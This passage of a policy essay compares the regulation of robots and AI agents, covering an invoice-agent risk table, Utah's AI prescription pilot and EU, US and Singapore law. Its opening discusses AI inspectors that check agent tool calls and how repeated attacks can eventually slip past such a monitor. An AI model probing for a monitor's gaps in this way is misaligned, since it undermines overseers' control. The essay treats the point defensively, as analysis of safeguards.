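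Doshi and colleagues likewise want something outside the agent to inspect every tool call before it takes effect. They argue that using a second AI model as the inspector makes the system more reliable but guarantees nothing. If the inspector has a 99% chance of catching each attack, independent of the others, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers also learn from their failures, so the real chance could be higher. This is one reason a failure rate like those for robot safety controllers would mean little for an AI inspector.

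A simple program can check an amount or an account number much more easily than it can judge whether a contract is fair. It also needs correct information. Doshi and colleagues' rules depend on labels that mark data as private or a tool as able to send information outside the firm. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, includes some labels, with a warning not to trust them unless they come from a trusted source. If a label is wrong, even a correct rule can fail, as a machine's well-built safety stop can fail when its camera is poor.

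Identical agents can also all fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent, and each has a 5% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 50 firms suffer one each year, and an insurer can plan for that. If the failures all come from one flaw in the shared model, there may be none for 19 years and 1,000 in the next. The average is the same, but the insurer may go bankrupt in the bad year. Robots that share software have this problem too, though a faulty robot arm can hurt only the people near it.

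### An agent that pays supplier invoices

Suppose a firm has an agent pay its 20,000 invoices a year, which average $2,000 each. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order, checks for duplicates and sends the payment. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists these as separate functions, so a cautious firm could automate the reading and leave payment to its staff.

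In a machine-style assessment, the yearly cost of each hazard is the number of losses it causes each year multiplied by the average loss, after subtracting any money the firm recovers. The figures below are assumed and only illustrate the method.

| Hazard | Times a year | Average loss | Yearly cost | Safeguard | Remaining yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an invoice twice | 40 | $400 | $16,000 | Payment system rejects invoices it has already paid | $1,600 |
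| Pays the wrong amount | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 | Amount must match the purchase order | $2,000 |
| Pays a fraudster | 2 | $30,000 | $60,000 | Only staff can change bank details, after phoning the supplier | $3,000 |
| Misreads a rule and makes hundreds of wrong payments | 0.05 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | Daily limit of $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Halts halfway through a batch | 4 | $5,000 | $20,000 | Separate payment record, and staff who can take over | $4,000 |
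| Total | | | $166,000 | | $15,600 |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the expected cost. The exposure for duplicates and wrong amounts is the 20,000 invoices, while the exposure for fraud is the number of false invoices that criminals send, which could rise sharply if they learned that the agent was easy to fool.

The remaining $5,000 for mass errors is the yearly average of a $100,000 loss once in 20 years, assuming that someone notices the problem within a day and the firm recovers half the money. The daily limit also has to be outside the agent's control. If the limit failed in one case out of ten, the yearly cost of mass errors would almost double to $9,500.

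Having an employee approve every payment would take 333 hours a year at a minute each, and people who approve thousands of correct payments stop looking closely. In a test in *GreyZone* (2026), a banking assistant chose the wrong payee and then asked the user to confirm the payment, which helps only if the user notices the wrong name. *A2AS* (2025) doubts that employees can verify invoice details at scale and suggests human confirmation for sensitive items such as bank accounts. If suppliers change their details 200 times a year, confirming each change with a ten-minute phone call would take only 33 hours.

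Some hazards lie outside both the agent and the payment system. *TRACE* (2026) gives an invented example in which an agent checks a $45,000 invoice, finds it is below a $50,000 threshold and follows the standard procedure. The root cause of the error is the step where the agent looks up that procedure. An employee who never updates the firm's payment rules can therefore cause a loss even if the agent follows them perfectly.

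Whether $15,600 is tolerable depends partly on how much the firm's clerks lose now. If they lose $30,000 a year, the agent loses less on average, though it could repeat one mistake several hundred times in an afternoon, which a clerk is unlikely to do. The table also leaves out harm that is hard to price, such as a leak of a supplier's bank details or a small supplier going bankrupt while it waits to be paid.

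### Two objections

These limits partly defeat the purpose of a general agent, and Doshi and colleagues openly accept less autonomy in return for stronger guarantees. But a firm doesn't have to restrict every action equally. It can let an agent read and draft freely while restricting payments and deletions, so the agent loses freedom mainly where a mistake would be serious.

A deeper objection is Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Each added safeguard makes the system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. The Moerdijk explosion seems to support him, since a protection system helped cause it. *Beyond Normal Accidents* replies that the only engineering remedy Perrow considers is redundancy, meaning backup parts. Removing an agent's permission to delete files simplifies the system, so his argument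 doesn't apply to that safeguard. It applies much better to a plan that adds several layers of AI inspectors.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing AI on a narrow task, with oversight that loosens in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-approved pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot serves only adults, excludes severe acne and prescribes only treatments applied to the skin. The system uses facial images and the patient's answers to select only from approved treatments.

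ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. From the 101st to the 500th patient, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, a physician reviews a sample of cases, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a human. ABC News puts the sample at 10% each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews.

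Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the company for 12 months to the activities in its approved proposal. The agreement's protections include keeping test systems separate from live ones.

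By the 3/n rule, meeting the safety target of 500 patients without a serious event would show only that the risk is probably below 0.6%, or one patient in 167. Most of the protection comes from the choice of task. Nolla calls acne treatment low-risk and well understood, and the short list of creams and gels limits the possible harm, much as bolting a robot arm to the floor limits its reach. Five hundred patients would be far too few to justify letting an AI system prescribe heart drugs.

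Whether a system meets the agreement target depends on how agreement is counted. In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The figure was 97% if a second physician's approval also counted, so the system would meet a 95% target only under this broader count.

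Physicians' groups object to any loosening of oversight. Responding to the Doctronic pilot, the head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. Nolla's stages partly address this concern, but a 10% sample is much better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If the system makes the same error with 20 patients, a random sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to 10% for a serious error that affects only one patient, though a side effect might also bring that case to a physician's attention.

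## Do these intuitions mislead policy on agents?

The common view that robots are safe and agents are unreliable doesn't seem to have shaped the law. If anything, EU law is stricter about robots. The maker of a household humanoid has to assess its hazards before selling it and pay compensation if a defect injures someone, while an agent that pays a company's invoices falls outside the EU's main safety duties for AI. No known study shows that public or expert perceptions caused this difference. A more likely mistake is assuming that laws for machines with a fixed job will work for robots that accept any instruction.

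### How EU law divides AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI of every kind. The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023) covers machines with or without AI and will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) amended both laws in July 2026. The table shows the result.

| Type of AI | Example | Main duties | Apply from |
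|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a machine | Software that stops a robot near people | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to come | 20 January 2027, and 2 August 2028 for the AI requirements |
| Part of another regulated product | Safety software in a lift | High-risk duties in the AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Stand-alone software for a listed use | Program that screens job applicants | High-risk duties in the AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
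| General-purpose model | Language model behind an agent | Documentation, plus risk testing and incident reports for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other software | Agent that pays a firm's invoices | Few specific duties | Varies |

Duties for high-risk systems include managing risks, keeping records, allowing human oversight and showing that the system is accurate and secure. The listed high-risk uses are in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on what it is used for. The same language model could be part of a high-risk system when it rejects job applicants but not when it pays suppliers.

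The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. If a company first sells a high-risk agent before the new date, the duties won't apply until the company significantly changes the agent's design. This exemption doesn't cover agents for public authorities. Companies update agents often, so regulators will have to decide which updates count as significant.

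The AI Act's high-risk duties would have applied directly to machinery, but under a special arrangement the European Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that how well this works depends on what the Commission writes.

The 2026 amendments list "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes that show which kinds of system a testing body is qualified to assess. The code may help a regulator find a competent tester, but it doesn't give an agent's maker any new duties. More supervision may come through the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. Its enforcement role grew in July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

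### Software as a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs inside a robot or on a remote server. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove only that a defect caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is too complex for them to prove this, a court can presume it when a defect seems likely. The manufacturer remains responsible for software updates under its control. Breaking the safety rules for AI or machinery counts as evidence of a defect, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

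The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not purely financial losses. If a personal agent deletes someone's family photos, they may be able to claim the cost of recovering them, but the directive gives them no claim for savings the agent sends to the wrong account.

### The United States and Singapore

Americans who work beside robots rely mostly on a general rule in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA also has rules on machine guards and on cutting the power before maintenance, but no standard specifically for robots. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, although OSHA can use it as evidence that an employer should have known about a hazard. NIOSH is still asking which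 hazards matter most for humanoid robots.

None of these duties covers an agent that pays the wrong supplier, since nobody gets hurt. NIST has so far taken a voluntary approach to agents. In January 2026 it asked for information on how to secure them against attack, and in February it started an initiative on agent standards.

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, warns that an agent that can make payments or update a customer database may take wrong or unauthorised actions. The framework advises firms to choose suitable uses for an agent and limit its tools, data and autonomy before deploying it. It also advises them to test the agent, restrict it to approved services, train its users, and decide where a human must approve an action.

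This is close to the order an integrator follows with a robot arm, setting limits before instructing workers. It also directly addresses hazards like those in the invoice example. Compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. Singapore updated the framework in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

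### A lost million and a broken arm

Suppose two products go on sale in 2027. One is an AI agent that misreads a payment rule and sends €1 million of a firm's money to the wrong suppliers overnight. The other is a household humanoid robot that loses its balance and breaks a child's arm.

| | Agent loses €1 million | Home robot breaks a child's arm |
|---|---|---|
| EU, before the harm | No high-risk duties, some duties for the maker of the underlying model | Risk assessment and safety requirements under machinery or consumer-product law |
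| EU, after the harm | Claims under contract or for negligence | Accident report if the injury is serious, possible recall, and a claim without proof of carelessness |
| US, before the harm | Voluntary NIST guidance | Mostly voluntary standards |
| US, after the harm | Mainly claims under contract | Possible report to the consumer-safety regulator, possible recall, and a claim under state product-liability law |

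The firm that loses the money has to rely mainly on its contract with the agent's supplier. If the contract limits compensation to a year's fees of €50,000, the firm bears 95% of the loss unless the suppliers who were paid by mistake return the money. The European Commission proposed making it easier to sue for negligence over AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The firm also has its own duty under the AI Act to take measures to support its employees' understanding of AI. Since July 2026 the Act has stated that the firm doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so the duty is unlikely to stop a bad payment rule from reaching the agent.

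The child's family has a much stronger position, though it isn't certain which safety rules the robot had to meet. The law firm SKW Schwarz says humanoids generally count as machinery, but the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly an appliance, and a manufacturer might argue that a humanoid that vacuums is one too.

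If that argument succeeded, the robot would come under the electrical or radio rules and the General Product Safety Regulation, which has been in force since December 2024 according to Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026). It would still have to be safe, but the machinery rules on autonomous behaviour wouldn't apply. The robot that works closest to children could therefore be subject to less specific rules than the same model in a factory.

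### Using robot records to judge agents

We can't infer from a low death rate among industrial robots whether an agent will pay the right supplier. The laws don't appear to rely on that inference. The European Union lists risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack when explaining the AI Act's high-risk duties, and treats them as additional to the ordinary hazards of a product.

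The methods behind machinery law are more useful for agents than the injury figures. When the Commission decides which machines need stricter assessment, it must consider how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it could affect and how often they are exposed. It must also consider accident data from at least the previous four years. An agent with access to 100,000 customer accounts would score badly on the number of people affected, and on reversibility if it could delete records without a backup. But the Commission couldn't complete this assessment for agents, because nobody knows how many tasks they carry out or how often they cause harm.

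A new type of robot has no accident record for regulators to examine. The European Union partly allows for this by letting the Commission apply the strictest assessment to a type of machine that poses serious risks when methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain.

### Does machinery law already cover general-purpose robots?

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reviewed policy in the US, EU and UK. They describe embodied AI as combining the physical body of a conventional robot with the autonomy of a software agent. They are concerned that existing rules cover conventional robots, which have little autonomy, and self-driving cars much better than robots that combine the two.

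They rated how well policy covers 12 risks for conventional robots, self-driving cars and software agents. They found serious gaps for all three in five risks: job losses, inequality, concentration of power, emotional attachment and the transformation of society. Physical risks had better coverage, mostly through laws for cars, drones and machinery. So did privacy risks, mainly through the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. A self-driving car is easier to certify than a general-purpose robot because it stays on roads, while the robot may enter a home, a school and a shop in one day.

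Perlo and colleagues also identify gaps in how governments check these robots. No suitable certification process exists for robots that work in so many places, there are few good safety tests for them, and the rules on monitoring them after sale are vague. They make five recommendations:

- **Research.** Governments should fund work on robot safety, including tests for hacking, for groups of robots, and for the gap between simulation and the real world.
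- **Certification.** A robot should pass safety tests before public use, and its maker should publish how it was trained and where it is meant to work. Governments could legally restrict it to those places and audit its maker. A toy would face easier tests than a self-driving limousine.
- **Standards.** Industry should develop standards faster than legislators can, and robots should carry recorders that store sensor data from the minutes before an accident.
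- **Liability.** The law should name who is responsible for a fully autonomous robot, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act does for self-driving cars. It should also settle what happens when new software runs on old hardware.
- **Social effects.** Governments should plan support for people who lose their jobs, consider taxes that limit the concentration of power, study emotional dependence on robots, and decide whether some settings should be off-limits.

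Certification would help most with the household humanoid, provided each certificate covers specific jobs. But if every new job needs a new certificate, the robot loses much of its appeal as a general-purpose machine. The last recommendation deals with real problems but would not stop a robot from falling on a child.

Perlo and colleagues answer several objections to regulation. Buyers may prefer safe robots, but competition can push companies to sell too early. Short battery life and limited movement reduce the danger for now, though better hardware will remove those limits. Safer language models would help but wouldn't fix a sensor fault or a mismatch between the software and the body.

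Parts of their analysis were too pessimistic or are now out of date. They describe the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act as contradictory because the first requires a year of safety data and the second at least six months of logs. A manufacturer can satisfy both by keeping everything for a year, although Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the two laws require different kinds of data. The 2026 amendments should remove most of this overlap for machinery. The new Product Liability Directive also resolves part of the question about updates.

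They were too optimistic about outside testing. They write that outside assessors test whether machines meet the EU's requirements, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists only six categories for which this is compulsory. Two of them cover systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions and whose behaviour can evolve. A humanoid whose AI model chooses its chores, but whose safety functions are conventional, may not fall into either category, in which case its maker could assess it without an outside assessor.

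### What the machinery rules require of a humanoid

The Machinery Regulation is demanding as written. A power failure must not create a hazard, which is difficult for a robot that falls over when it loses power. The emergency stop must not create additional risks either, so a stop that drops the robot onto someone would break the rule. A manufacturer that can't fully meet a requirement with current technology must come as close as possible, but how close that is remains very much open to dispute while the standard for humanoids in factories is still a draft.

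The rule that best fits a general-purpose robot covers machines with evolving behaviour and some autonomy, and says their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This works well for a robot that carries medicines between a hospital pharmacy and a ward. But Mahler points out that in a home, users often choose the tasks and change them frequently. If the manufacturer defines the task as "household chores", the rule allows the robot to carry a knife past a toddler as well as wipe a table.

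The definition of machinery has a similar weakness, because it refers to parts "joined together for a specific application". A humanoid that its maker advertises for any job fits this wording awkwardly, even if lawyers usually treat it as machinery.

A genuine certificate under machinery law can therefore leave open the most important question, which is how a robot would respond to every instruction a customer might give it. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported in September that the humanoid Mornine had received EU certificates for machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity from TÜV Rheinland, a testing organisation. Its maker, AiMOGA, called it the first humanoid with such certification for both hardware and software. The machinery certificate covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety.

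Other researchers doubt that current law is enough. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) finds few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks specific to humanoids or service robots. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) objects that the AI Act puts a robot that comforts a grieving child in the same risk class as a program that recommends videos. This criticism of the Act's classes is fair, but the robot would also have to meet product-safety rules that don't apply to the program.

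### Does bodily harm get too much priority?

Liability law gives priority to bodily harm, since the family of the child with a broken arm has a claim that the firm with the missing million lacks. This priority is partly justified, because money can replace lost money and a firm, unlike a toddler, can insure itself or negotiate a better contract.

The justification is weaker when an agent causes small losses to many people. Suppose a company's billing agent overcharges 200,000 customers by €40 each. They lose €8 million in total, but few will notice and almost nobody will sue over €40. A regulator who ranks harms by how shocking a single case looks would put the broken arm first and might never hear about the billing agent.

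But EU law doesn't consistently give priority to physical harm. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and education, where a bad decision leaves no physical injury. The duties for these uses start eight months before those for AI in products such as lifts. The 2026 amendments also banned one kind of software, AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, a year before the duties for listed high-risk uses. The official explanation cites the spread of "nudification" apps and an "urgent need" for a ban.

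This suggests legislators can act quickly on software harm when the victims are easy to identify, but financial losses from agents are harder to see.

### The case for different rules

Robot law and agent law may differ for reasons unrelated to intuition. EU product law exists partly so that companies can sell the same machine in every member state. Since the 1980s it has set broad safety goals and left the technical details to standards. Mahler counts more than a thousand such standards for machinery. An integrator can measure how hard an arm presses on a hand and compare the result with a limit, but there is no comparable instrument for measuring how badly an agent might misunderstand a payment rule.

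The law also regulates some AI by what it does to people rather than by whether it has a body. Mahler's example is software that reads workers' emotions, which the AI Act prohibits in the workplace whether it runs on a robot or a laptop.

This explanation is convincing for machinery, but less so for the lack of rules for agents. Unfair hiring is hard to measure too, and the EU regulates it anyway. Timing may be a better explanation, since the EU wrote the AI Act's list of high-risk uses before companies commonly gave agents access to payments and live databases.

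It may also be right to doubt agents by default. A new machine has to be shown to be safe before it goes on sale, and an agent with a new job has no record showing that it is safe. Policymakers can act on this doubt without banning agents. Singapore's guidance, for example, advises firms to limit what each agent can do. A policymaker can reasonably take this approach without assuming that robots are safe.

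### Did perceptions shape these rules?

A 2017 European Parliament resolution is the most direct sign that popular images of robots reached lawmakers. Mahler reports that it mentions Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and quotes Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The resolution called for broad new legislation on robots and AI, but it had no legal force. The Machinery Regulation that followed doesn't use the word "robot", and Mahler calls it a "limited and conservative" response. Fiction may have helped put robots on the agenda, but there is little sign of it in the final requirements.

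The European Union also says little about public feeling in its official reasons for the 2026 changes. It cites late standards, heavy costs for companies and consultations with stakeholders. Legislators may have left out political motives, so this is only weak evidence that public opinion didn't matter.

Research on public opinion about AI regulation mostly studies what makes people support rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of Germans to model how beliefs, information and political views combine to produce that support, but doesn't test whether support changes the law. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) calls public opinion a "well-established antecedent to policy-making" but adds that opinion on AI regulation is poorly understood. A general link between opinion and policy doesn't show that fear of robots or doubt about agents produced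 any particular rule.

American policy on AI doesn't closely match public opinion. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. But NIST's work on agents remains voluntary. Public worry may take years to affect legislation, or companies and officials may have more influence than voters.

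Researchers could look for a causal link between perceptions and policy by comparing successive drafts of a law with polls, news coverage and accident data from the same months. If legislators tightened the rules for humanoids just after a widely shared video of one falling on someone, with no new injury figures, that would be some evidence that perceptions mattered. Researchers could then interview the drafters to check whether the video was the reason.
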